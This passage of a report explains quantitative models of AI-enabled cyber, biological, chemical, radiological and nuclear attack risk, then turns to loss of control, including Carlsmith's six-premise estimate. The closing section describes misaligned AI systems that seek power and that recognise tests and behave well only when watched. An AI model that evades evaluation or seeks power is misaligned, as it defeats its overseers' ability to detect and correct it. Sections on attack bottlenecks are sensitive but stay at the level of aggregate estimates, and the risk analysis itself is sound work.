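The researchers considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to mark the answers. They kept Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, which can be ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. Its tasks have no natural order of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank them and asked an expert to check part of the ranking.

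Each risk factor depends on one of the two benchmarks. BountyBench informs the estimates for getting in, running code and gaining higher access rights, as well as the numbers of actors and attempts. Cybench informs those for spreading through the network, encrypting files and extracting a ransom. Some of these links are weak. The team doubts that the size of a ransom is closely related to either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which is central to phishing, so the phishing scenario, which has the largest estimated rise, is among those the benchmarks suit least.

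The published results compare the no-AI baseline with two levels of AI. The first, "state of the art", represents AI in late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and OpenAI's o3 scored 12.5% on BountyBench. The second, "saturated", represents AI that reliably solves every task in both benchmarks. At both levels, the team assumes that attackers have full use of the AI, unrestricted by safeguards.

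### From ranges to a distribution of risk

Experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor. For a probability, the team fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve confined to values between 0 and 1. For a quantity such as the number of attackers, it uses a PERT distribution, a type of beta distribution defined by a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is:

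mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

If the lowest number of attackers is 50, the most likely 100 and the highest 400, the mean is about 142. A modeller who used the most likely value would understate the mean by 29%.

The team then ran a Monte Carlo simulation in which each draw took all its values from one expert, picked at random. For ransomware attacks that use late-2025 AI against small firms, 100,000 draws gave a 90% range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year. This range describes uncertainty about the average yearly harm. The team did not model how much harm varies from year to year, so the range does not mean that losses would exceed $1.75 billion in one year out of 20.

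### Dividing an increase among the factors

An invented example shows how modellers can work out which factors account for a rise in risk. Without AI, 100 actors make 10 attempts each, succeed 5% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, for a total of $50 million a year. AI then raises all four factors:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier | Logarithm of multiplier | Share of the rise |
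|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 0.405 | 32% |
| Attempts per actor | 10 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.182 | 14% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 0.470 | 37% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.25 million | 1.25 | 0.223 | 17% |
| Expected harm per year | $50 million | $180 million | 3.6 | 1.281 | 100% |

The extra $130 million cannot be divided directly among the factors, because each factor's contribution depends on the order of the changes. A higher chance of success adds $30 million if it comes first, but $67.5 million if it comes last, after the other factors have grown. Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result, average each factor's contribution over every possible order.

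When factors multiply, logarithms make the averaging unnecessary. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each factor adds the same amount whatever the order. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate the Shapley value of a factor as the logarithm of its multiplier. They divide it by the sum of all the logarithms, ignoring minus signs, to get a percentage.

The percentages can mislead in two ways. First, they show how a change divides among the factors but not how large it is, so a factor could account for 60% of a rise too small to matter. Second, a factor that falls gets a negative share. If damage in the example fell to $0.8 million instead of rising, its share would be −17% and the other three factors' shares would stay the same, even though total risk would rise only 2.3-fold.

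### Results of the nine models

With late-2025 AI, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. With saturated AI, the estimates were higher still. No single factor dominated across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help either skilled or unskilled attackers more. AI tended to help most with the attack steps of getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, but this varied a lot between scenarios.

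Nearly all of these figures rest on estimates from LLM-simulated experts. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the results across all nine scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, and one human expert checked for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated ones did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and offer them mainly for comparisons and for others to criticise.

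The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor to the change. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would attract the police and that criminals lack the infrastructure to carry them out. Later evidence suggests otherwise. According to Anthropic's 2026 report, one criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, a far faster rate than the 200 attempts a year assumed for ransomware groups.

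The paired scenarios gave mixed evidence on whether attackers would move to larger targets. AI increased the number of attackers targeting small firms but barely increased the number targeting large ones. For power utilities, the number of attackers grew more for the large target than for the small one, but successful attacks grew less.

The two apparent decreases, in state espionage and ransomware against large firms, are probably artefacts. The simulated experts argued that current AI could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. That may happen on a first attempt, but attackers can stop using a tool that hinders them.

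Murray and colleagues also point to a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. The earlier range of 50 to 400 attackers, with 100 most likely, had a mean of 142. If a simulated expert thinks AI would raise the most likely number to 105 but gives a range of 80 to 130, the mean falls by 26% to 105, even though the expert predicted a small increase.

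The same problem could have made some of the seven increases too small. Human modellers set the baseline ranges and a language model set the ranges for AI-assisted attacks, so part of every measured change may come from switching estimators. Using the same estimators for both sets would remove this source of error.

### Has AI reached the saturated level?

The "state of the art" setting in these cyberattack models is now more than a year old. It was probably too low even when the team set it, because the published BountyBench results did not include the newest AI models. The saturated level may therefore better describe AI in December 2026.

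Other tests suggest that the best models have reached that level on Cybench and may have done so on BountyBench. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack that would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The Cybench puzzles are shorter and more self-contained. The success reported in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is more relevant to BountyBench, because the BountyBench tasks used in the risk models also require an AI to find a flaw by itself. But a badly configured network can be easier to break into than well-tested software, and in Irregular's tests GPT-6 Astra solved none of the hardest challenges on real products.

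If AI has reached the saturated level, the higher estimates describe what attackers could do now with unrestricted access to the newest models. For ransomware against small firms, the simulated experts' most likely total then rises from $103 million to $196 million a year, and the top of the 90% range rises from $1.75 billion to $2.9 billion. These figures still don't estimate today's risk, because most attackers don't have those models without safeguards, and because Murray and colleagues kept defences fixed, although defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws. The risk models also have no setting above saturated, so further progress in AI would not change the estimates.

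### Google DeepMind's model of costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measure how much AI could reduce the cost of an attack. They compare their approach to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods, and the team proposes tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks. Drawing on more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, the team chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown flaws.

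To find the expensive phases, the team asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 major attacks since 2010. For each phase, the experts estimated how many days of work a typical Google security specialist would need to repeat it without AI, along with any other expenses. The team converted the time into money at $500,000 a year and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

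| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the attack software | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Achieving the final goal | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the attack software | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling it remotely | 3 | 6% |
| Installing it | 2 | 3% |

Suppose an attack's costs follow these averages. If AI made preparing the software ten times cheaper, the total cost would fall by 32%, and the same budget would pay for about 1.5 times as many attacks. If it also made reconnaissance ten times cheaper, the total would fall by half. Making installation free would save only 3%. An AI model's high score on a test of installation skills would therefore be much less worrying than the same score on a test of preparing attack software.

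The team then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. It passed 40% of the tests on avoiding detection but only 6% of those on exploiting flaws. The team concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale. Those scores are long out of date, but the cost shares can be reused with newer scores as long as the basket still resembles real attacks.

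Some AI developers have used cost or time savings to define dangerous capabilities. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the AI company Magic set its cyber threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks. An early OpenAI framework proposed a threshold of doubled productivity on key hacking tasks, but the company later dropped it.

The cost model includes work that the SaferAI models only partly show. In the small-firm ransomware model, Murray and colleagues give reconnaissance and the preparation of resources a 100% chance of success, because an attack cannot start without them. Any help from AI with these steps can therefore appear only as more attempts or better odds at later steps. But a step that is almost certain to succeed can still take months of work. In Google DeepMind's survey, reconnaissance and preparing the attack software were the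 most expensive phases, together making up 55% of the cost.

But cost alone doesn't measure the chance of success or the harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also argues that probabilities may be easier than costs to compare across kinds of risk. Dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success gives the average cost per successful attack. If an attempt costs $20,000 and works 5% of the time, each success costs $400,000 on average. If AI halves the cost of an attempt and raises the chance of success to 8%, that average falls to $125,000. A model that included only the change in cost or only the change in probability would miss much of this fall.

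### GovAI's model of computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models attacks by worms, which are malicious programs that spread from one computer to another by themselves. It considers only worms that erase, encrypt or corrupt data. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage in 2017. Both could have done more damage, because WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion.

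They argue that the one skill most attackers lack for making such a worm is the ability to develop an "elite exploit". This is code that takes control of a machine remotely, with at least administrator privileges and without the victim clicking on anything, and that works on more than 10 million systems. Their best evidence is a natural experiment. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and within two months attackers had used them in both worms.

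The model combines how many attackers could build such a worm, how willing they would be to release it, and how much damage it would do. Willingness is hard to estimate, but individual hackers regularly released worms from 1998 to 2005, when computers were easier to attack. The chance of a release depends heavily on willingness, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 10,000 moderately skilled hackers, the low end of the study's estimate, and AI enables a quarter of them to build an elite exploit. The chance of at least one release in a given year would be 92% if 1 in 1,000 of those 2,500 people released a worm each year, but only 2.5% if 1 in 100,000 did.

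Halstead and Righetti, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026. They asked what would happen if anyone could download an AI without safeguards that enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. The risk model implied that expected damage from the year's first major worm would rise by between roughly $1 billion and $10 billion. When respondents estimated the total risk directly, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

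Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, who disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. Unlike SaferAI's baseline, GovAI's is a world in which AI stops improving, so it includes the help from AI that attackers already had in 2025. A threefold increase in this study would be larger if measured from a world without AI.

The median expert expected AI to reach the specified level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because of Claude Mythos. They don't think the condition has been met, since nobody had released a version of the model without strong safeguards when they wrote. But they find it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it.

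Respondents also considered two ways a developer could reduce the risk: keeping its model proprietary, with safeguards, or giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before letting anyone download it. The median respondent expected either measure to help, but opinions differed greatly on how much. Several thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers. That would still be valuable against worms, because those are the attackers AI would newly enable, while the most capable states can already develop elite exploits.

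### Rare, very large losses

A single attack as damaging as NotPetya would cause about as much harm as 98 years of ransomware against small firms in SaferAI's baseline. None of SaferAI's nine scenarios covers a worm that spreads worldwide. The closest in scale is sabotage of a major power utility, which could cost billions of dollars. The PERT distribution also has a fixed maximum, so no simulated attack can do more damage than the highest value fitted to an expert's range. This limit is reasonable for an attack on one small firm but would be a serious fault in a model of a worm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to include extreme losses in an average, and suggest modelling those losses separately.

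Google DeepMind's survey includes both WannaCry and NotPetya, but only to estimate what they cost to carry out. The average cost of achieving the attackers' final goal was $525,000 across all 13 attacks, but $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign. The average is therefore a poor guide to which attackers could afford the most ambitious operations. It can't be used to estimate harm either, because a worm can do $10 billion of damage without costing its makers much more than an ordinary attack.

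Of the three, only the GovAI model estimates the chance of a loss above a given size, such as $10 billion. Its narrow scope makes this possible, since respondents can picture one kind of event and compare it with two real ones. But it also excludes physical sabotage, espionage and worms that change their own code after release. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues have since demonstrated a worm in the laboratory that uses AI to adapt its attack to each machine (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). Ordinary worms rely on flaws chosen in advance, so repairing those flaws can stop them. A worm that finds a different way into each machine would be harder to stop, and obtaining an elite exploit might no longer be the main bottleneck.

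## Models of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks

The cyberattack models fix the attacker's target and method in advance. Such models can be used to estimate how dangerous one route is, but not how much blocking that route would reduce the risk, because the attacker might take another. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to model the attacker's choices too in its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism risk, but its method drew an objection that applies to any model of deliberate attack.

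### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

A presidential directive required DHS to assess biological threats regularly, so the government could decide how to divide its biodefence spending. DHS completed the first assessment in January 2006 and issued its report that October, according to the National Research Council, an advisory body that reviewed the work at the department's request.

The assessment used an event tree, a method Rasmussen's team had applied to reactor failures such as stuck valves. For bioterrorism, the tree branches on which weapon a group chooses, which target it picks and whether anyone stops it.

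The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found that the department's assessment contained mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and that its models were far more detailed than the data could support. Its more basic criticism was that DHS had assigned fixed probabilities to attackers' choices, as if they were random equipment failures. Attackers can study the defences and strike where they are weakest, so protecting one target can make an attack on another more likely.

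### An attacker with two targets

In a hypothetical example, an attacker will strike either a station or a stadium this year. An attack would kill 100 people at the station or 50 at the stadium. Past attacks suggest a 70% chance that the attacker will choose the station and a 30% chance of the stadium. The defender can spend the whole budget on one place and cut deaths there by 80%, or split it and cut deaths at each place in proportion to its share of the money.

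| Defence | Expected deaths if the 70% and 30% stay fixed | Deaths if the attacker picks the deadliest option left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 100 |
| Whole budget on the station | 29 | 50 |
| Three-quarters on the station, one-quarter on the stadium | 40 | 40 |

Splitting the budget between the station and the stadium is better against an attacker who responds to defences, because it leaves no weak spot to move to. If the defender spends everything on the station, such an attacker will notice the guards, go to the stadium and kill 50 people. Spending everything on the station is best only if the attack probabilities are fixed, as the event tree assumes, so using the tree here leads to both the wrong total and the wrong defence.

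Defenders of event trees reply that a probability can express the analyst's uncertainty about an attacker's deliberate choice, as when a chess player thinks there is a 70% chance that the opponent will move the queen. Analysts can also ask intelligence experts for new probabilities under each defence, so the estimated probability of an attack on the station would fall once guards arrived. This works in principle, but it requires new judgments for every defence under consideration, and the experts have to work out the attacker's reaction in their heads. DHS (2008) wrote a technical reply to a draft of the critique. After the final version came out, DHS promised to adopt the recommendations that were credible, substantiated and actionable, but left itself to decide which ones qualified.

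The alternatives model the attacker's reasoning. In a decision tree, the modeller works out which option best serves the attacker's aims and assumes that the attacker takes it. A game model also includes the defender, who moves first, knowing that the attacker will see the defences and respond. The split budget in the table is the solution to that game. Both methods assume that the modeller knows the attacker's aims and that the attacker reasons well, but real attackers may be confused, badly informed or fixed on one target.

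Adversarial risk analysis relaxes those assumptions. The modeller uses Monte Carlo simulation to draw possible aims and beliefs for the attacker, then works out the attacker's best choice for each draw. The share of draws in which the attacker picks the station becomes the probability of a station attack in the tree. If the attacker may either respond to the defences or follow the old 70/30 habit, guarding only the station is the better policy when the chance of a response is below about 52%. The method doesn't supply that chance, but it shows that the decision depends on it.

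### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asks how many deaths a worrying result in a laboratory trial would imply. The model, published by GovAI, covers a single scenario in which one person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, makes and releases a contagious virus, causing an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them. The scenario excludes states, larger groups and non-contagious diseases, so Righetti treats the estimates as closer to a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

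The model multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × willingness × escalation × deaths per epidemic

Righetti counts people in three groups: those with a PhD in laboratory biology, those with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else with enough money to try. Righetti starts from US graduation records, adjusts the counts for age and wealth, and scales them up to the whole world.

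Laboratory success is the chance that someone who tries could make a known virus in a working laboratory without police interference. It depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti looked at how long terrorists had spent preparing past plots and, as a rough check, at how long ordinary people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. Righetti assumes that 32% of those who put in one month would last three months and 8% would last a year. In the survey behind the model, the median respondent thought a science graduate's chance of success would rise from 0.8% after three months to 7% after a year. Most successes therefore come from the few who persist, and AI would have to make beginners much faster to help those who give up early.

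Specialists disagree about how much of this work people can learn only by doing it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on such tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite an extremist who taught himself difficult chemical syntheses. The case shows that a determined amateur can succeed at demanding laboratory work, but estimating a success rate would also require counting the amateurs who failed.

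Operational success covers everything outside the laboratory work, including staying undetected. Righetti set its probability higher than the record of ordinary plots would suggest, because people capable enough to succeed in the laboratory are probably more capable in other ways.

Willingness is the share of people who would attempt an attack in a given year. Past cases involving weapons of this general kind suggest about one attempt a year per 100 million science graduates. Attempts to assassinate US presidents, which Righetti uses as a stand-in for rare and extreme violence, suggest about ten times as many. Survey answers implied a far higher rate than either, but Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question. Righetti sets the final figure for biology PhDs at ten times that for other graduates, reasoning that experts are more likely to think of such an attack and to expect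 it to work.

The model needs a separate factor for escalation because contagion has a threshold. If ten people are infected at the start and each case infects 0.9 others on average, the outbreak reaches about 100 cases and dies out. At 1.1, it can keep growing until immunity or countermeasures stop it. Righetti puts the chance of escalation at about 20%, with a range of 10% to 40%. The model uses 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million, based on natural epidemics since 1600.

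### From a trial result to expected deaths

Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. In the first, a three-month randomized trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus from 1% to 11%. In the second, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of government-appointed judges rates as satisfactory. The laboratory trial in Massachusetts did not find a ten-point gain like the one in the first test, though its margin of error was just wide enough to include one.

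The table shows Righetti's central values without and with this help. The last row is a straight multiplication of the rows above it.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
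| Successful releases per 1,000 years | 6 → 12 | 1.6 → 34 | 0.5 → 10 |

Righetti's report describes the operational figures as the share of attackers who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses them as success rates. The report also gives values other than 26% for people without a PhD, up to 50%, but 26% comes closest to reproducing the published results.

The total rises from about 8 to 57 releases per 1,000 years. With a 20% chance of escalation, the yearly chance of an epidemic goes from 0.16% to 1.1%, close to the 0.15% and 1.05% from Righetti's simulations. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million per life, a value that US agencies use to weigh costs against deaths avoided, the extra 12,000 deaths come to about $100 billion.

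In the simulations, AI increases the number of people able to make a virus elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but increases the risk only sevenfold. Most of the newly able people are graduates or laypeople, who are less likely to try than biology PhDs. PhDs' share of the risk falls from about three-quarters in the baseline to about a fifth with AI.

Only part of this increase comes from the trial result. If AI raised the graduates' laboratory success rate to 11% and changed nothing else, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.47%, roughly three times the baseline. The rest comes from effects that neither trial would measure. Righetti assumes that AI also doubles the PhDs' success rate, raises everyone else's tenfold, and makes people without a PhD twice as willing to try because they expect to succeed. The last assumption partly fixes the problem in the 2006 assessment, because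 the model's attackers respond to how easy an attack has become, but they still cannot switch to a different weapon.

Righetti keeps the estimate of operational success the same, even though the second test is about operations. Righetti reasons that AI's help with planning roughly cancels out the lower ability of the people who can now get through the laboratory stage.

### Ranges and sensitive inputs

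In the baseline, 90% of the simulated results lie between 146 and 35,000 deaths a year, and with AI they lie between about 1,200 and 305,000. The headline figures of 2,000 and 14,000 are medians. If the results follow a lognormal curve with those medians and ranges, the averages are about 8,000 and 58,000, and AI adds about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000. A government weighing the cost of safeguards against the deaths they would prevent needs the average, so the headline figures probably understate the case for acting.

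In the baseline, most of the uncertainty comes from how willing biology PhDs are to attack and how deadly the worst epidemics would be. Righetti also varied the inputs for science graduates alone. Raising their laboratory success to 10% left the estimate below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their willingness to attack to one in a million left it below 33,000. Raising both took it above 100,000. A trial can measure laboratory success, but nobody has a good way to measure willingness to attack.

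In a further scenario, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000, mainly because Righetti assumes each epidemic would kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own values. Their median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6% with AI, and their median for deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The agreement is limited evidence because all eleven had read a draft containing Righetti's figures. Even so, some reviewers gave 90% ranges for the same input that did not overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute's larger panel provides only a weak check on the baseline. Its estimate of 0.3% a year is within a factor of two of the baseline, but it covers different events, and Righetti used the panel's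 answers to set several inputs.

### Other models of AI-assisted attacks

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, divide a biological attack by a non-state group into research, procurement, building and deployment. Their main score is meant to resemble the expected number of casualties per incident, so it doesn't depend on how many people would attempt an attack, which is the weakest input in Righetti's model. However, comparing the danger with other dangers still requires an estimate of that number. A second, cumulative score is meant to cover total casualties.

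*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the six-step method from SaferAI's cyber models to biology as well, and concludes that the biological evidence is too thin to support a numerical threshold. Righetti had similarly thin evidence but published a range, estimating that AI adds between $10 billion and $1 trillion in damage a year. How useful this range is depends on the decision. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and removed a fifth of the added damage would be worth its cost even at the bottom of the range, but it is unclear from the range whether a measure that costs $50 billion would be.

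Halstead and Righetti's model of computer worms has a similar structure, but they can base their estimate of willingness on the years when individual hackers released worms, whereas nobody comparable has released an epidemic virus.

GovAI's *AI and Bomb Plots* distinguishes two ways AI could help people who plan attacks with conventional explosives. AI could make them more skilled or harder to detect. Suppose 30% of plotters have the skill to succeed and 40% of plots escape detection, so 12% of plots succeed. If the share with enough skill rose to 40%, 16% would succeed. If the share that escape detection rose to 60% instead, 18% would succeed. A test of technical knowledge would not measure the second effect.

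### Chemical attacks

A chemical weapon does not spread from person to person, so the number of people within reach of the release limits the harm. If an attack exposes 2,000 people and kills 1% of them, 20 people die, and a more effective attack in the same place could kill at most 2,000. A modeller can estimate that maximum from how many people use a building or a station. The average harm therefore depends much less on a guess about extreme outcomes than it does for an epidemic, and the modeller does not need an escalation factor.

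There are also more past attempts to count. Aum Shinrikyo's difficulties suggest modelling production and delivery as separate steps, because AI could help with one much more than the other. The maximum harm is far higher for states, which can make large quantities and attack repeatedly, so a model fitted to small groups would be of little use for estimating the harm from a war.

Diseases that do not spread between people need a similar model, but the maximum death toll can be much higher. Righetti cites a 1993 US government study which estimated that one very large attack of this kind would kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Righetti thinks only a group with considerable resources could plausibly carry out such an attack, so it falls outside the lone-attacker model.

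Changing the inputs to the biological models is not enough to make them cover chemical attacks. Hersman and Nelson, writing in TIME in February 2026, argue that the technical steps are too different for pandemic viruses to stand in for chemical weapons. They also think work on AI risk has focused too much on the lone attacker with a virus and neglected states and organised groups. This criticism partly applies to the models from Righetti, Kim and Potluri, and *Harmonizing*, since none of them gives an estimate for chemical, radiological or nuclear attacks.

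### Radiological attacks

Most of the harm from a radiological weapon would be contamination and its costs, so a model needs factors for the area contaminated, how long it stays closed, and the monthly cost of closure in lost business and relocation.

Suppose an attack closes 50 city blocks for a year, at a cost of $40 million a block. Even if nobody died, the $2 billion total would be equivalent to about 230 deaths at Righetti's value per life. If officials let people return after six months, the cost would halve. The harm therefore depends partly on safety standards and public trust, which the attacker does not control and a government can prepare in advance.

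The main obstacle to a radiological attack is getting the material, so modellers would learn little about the risk from an AI capability test unless they also estimated how easily people can get a strong radioactive source. AI might matter more to the response than to the attack, by helping officials map the contamination or by spreading false reports about it.

### Nuclear attacks

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which the difficulty of getting material limits how much information can help an attacker. Suppose a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of obtaining enough material, and a 20% chance of building a working weapon if it does. Its chance of success is then 1 in 50,000 a year. Even perfect technical advice could raise this only fivefold, to 1 in 10,000. An uplift study that reported only the fivefold increase would make AI look equally dangerous whether material was hard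 or easy to get.

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on an online forum, points out that uranium enrichment would stay expensive even if AI made all the expertise free. States can pay for it, so much of AI's possible effect on nuclear risk would come through its use in state programmes. Speed could matter more to a government than basic knowledge. If a secret programme takes eight years and inspectors have a 15% chance of finding it each year, it has a 27% chance of finishing undetected. If AI shortened the work to six years, that chance would rise to 38%.

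Decision trees and game models represent a handful of governments better than a yearly rate of attempts does, because each government weighs the value of a weapon against sanctions, discovery and retaliation, and watches what its rivals do. These models are less suited to a large population in which each person has a small chance of committing violence. However, Righetti notes that two well-known analysts of nuclear terrorism used similar models and came to vastly different conclusions. Such differences arise easily when a model has many steps. If an attack requires twenty independent steps, a 50% chance at each gives the attacker about a one in a million chance of success, while an 80% chance at each gives more than 1%.

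### What outsiders cannot check

A complete model of a biological attack would show which routes are easiest and which defences are weakest. If it were published, attackers could read it and might choose a route because the model ranked it as neglected. Modellers therefore withhold some of the evidence, so outsiders have to trust some results they cannot check.

Righetti withholds most of the reasoning behind the 20% chance of escalation, which draws on private conversations with experts, but offers to share more with some decision-makers. The estimated risk would be five times as high if the true chance were 100%, and a twentieth as high if it were 1%. Readers can't tell from the public evidence which is closer to the truth.

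Secret records could change the estimate of willingness even more. Righetti reports that the public record suggests about one case every three years of someone in the United States setting out to use one particular poison. Some specialists told Righetti that the true figure was more than ten a year, at least 30 times as many. Police may not disclose foiled plots. Nobody outside government can tell whether a similar gap exists for viruses.

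Reviewers with access to the secret material can help, but the department they criticise may have a say in what they publish. The National Research Council, for example, had to send its draft critique of DHS's work to DHS for a security review. Reviewing the *Reactor Safety Study* was easier because engineers elsewhere could compare its failure rates for pumps and valves with their own.

Righetti's partial solution is a public calculator in which anyone can change the inputs and see the new result. Outsiders can use it to check the arithmetic, see which assumptions most affect the result and enter their own estimates for the hidden ones. A government could also have two teams with access to the secret evidence estimate the same inputs separately, then publish how much their estimates differed. This would give outsiders some indication of how reliable the hidden judgments are without revealing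 the reasons for them to attackers.

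## Models of losing control of an AI system

Righetti could start the model of lone attackers by counting people with biology degrees, but a modeller of loss of control has no comparable population to count. There is also no past catastrophe to extrapolate from. The most serious publicly known case, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, caused no deaths.

Comparing the risk with and without AI cancels out some errors in the misuse models, but this doesn't work for loss of control. If Righetti had overestimated everyone's willingness to attack by a factor of ten, both totals would be ten times too high, but the increase would still be sevenfold. The risk of losing control of an AI system is zero without AI, so the modeller can't calculate a ratio, and any error in the inputs carries through to the result. A modeller can still compare a new AI model with an older one, or the same model with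 and without a safeguard.

Researchers also disagree about how control would be lost. Some expect that training will give capable systems aims of their own, and that these systems will seek power because it helps with almost any aim. Others see AI systems as tools that sometimes go wrong. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two writers known for their work on environmental controversies, argues there is little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition. The writers accept that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own.

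This dispute affects how to build the model. If failures come from faulty tools, they may occur at a fairly steady rate that analysts can measure in ordinary use. If they come from a hidden aim, a system might behave well for a long time and then fail in many places at once, so a count of past failures would be a poor guide to future ones.

Tests are also less informative, because AI systems can sometimes tell when researchers are testing them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with its developer's. If it passes a test that exposes 80% of misaligned systems and never raises a false alarm, that chance falls to about 2%. But if misaligned systems recognise the test three times out of four and then behave well, the test exposes only 20% of them, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%. Nobody knows how often systems recognise tests,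 so it is unclear which estimate is closer to the truth.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith circulated in 2021 and published in 2022. Carlsmith considers systems that have advanced abilities, can make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with more power over people and their surroundings. He breaks the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

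| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
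| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Written out, the calculation is:

P(catastrophe) = 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the total to more than 10%. Quite small changes to the premises' probabilities are enough to double the original total. For example, moving the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%. No experiment could show whether the right figure for the third premise is 40% or 46%, so a twofold difference between two such totals means little.

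Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives a 14% chance of a loss of control that does more than $1 trillion of damage, almost three times the headline figure. Most readers quote only the headline figure, but it excludes every disaster from which humanity recovers, so the 14% is more relevant to mass harm in general.

The figures also need updating as events settle some of the premises. Someone who thinks today's AI already makes the first premise true would replace 65% with 100%, which raises the total to 7.9% if nothing else changes. But Carlsmith's estimates for the later premises should probably change too, because they allow for such systems arriving as late as the 2060s, and developers who have them in the 2020s have had less time to learn how to control them.

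### Do long chains understate the risk?

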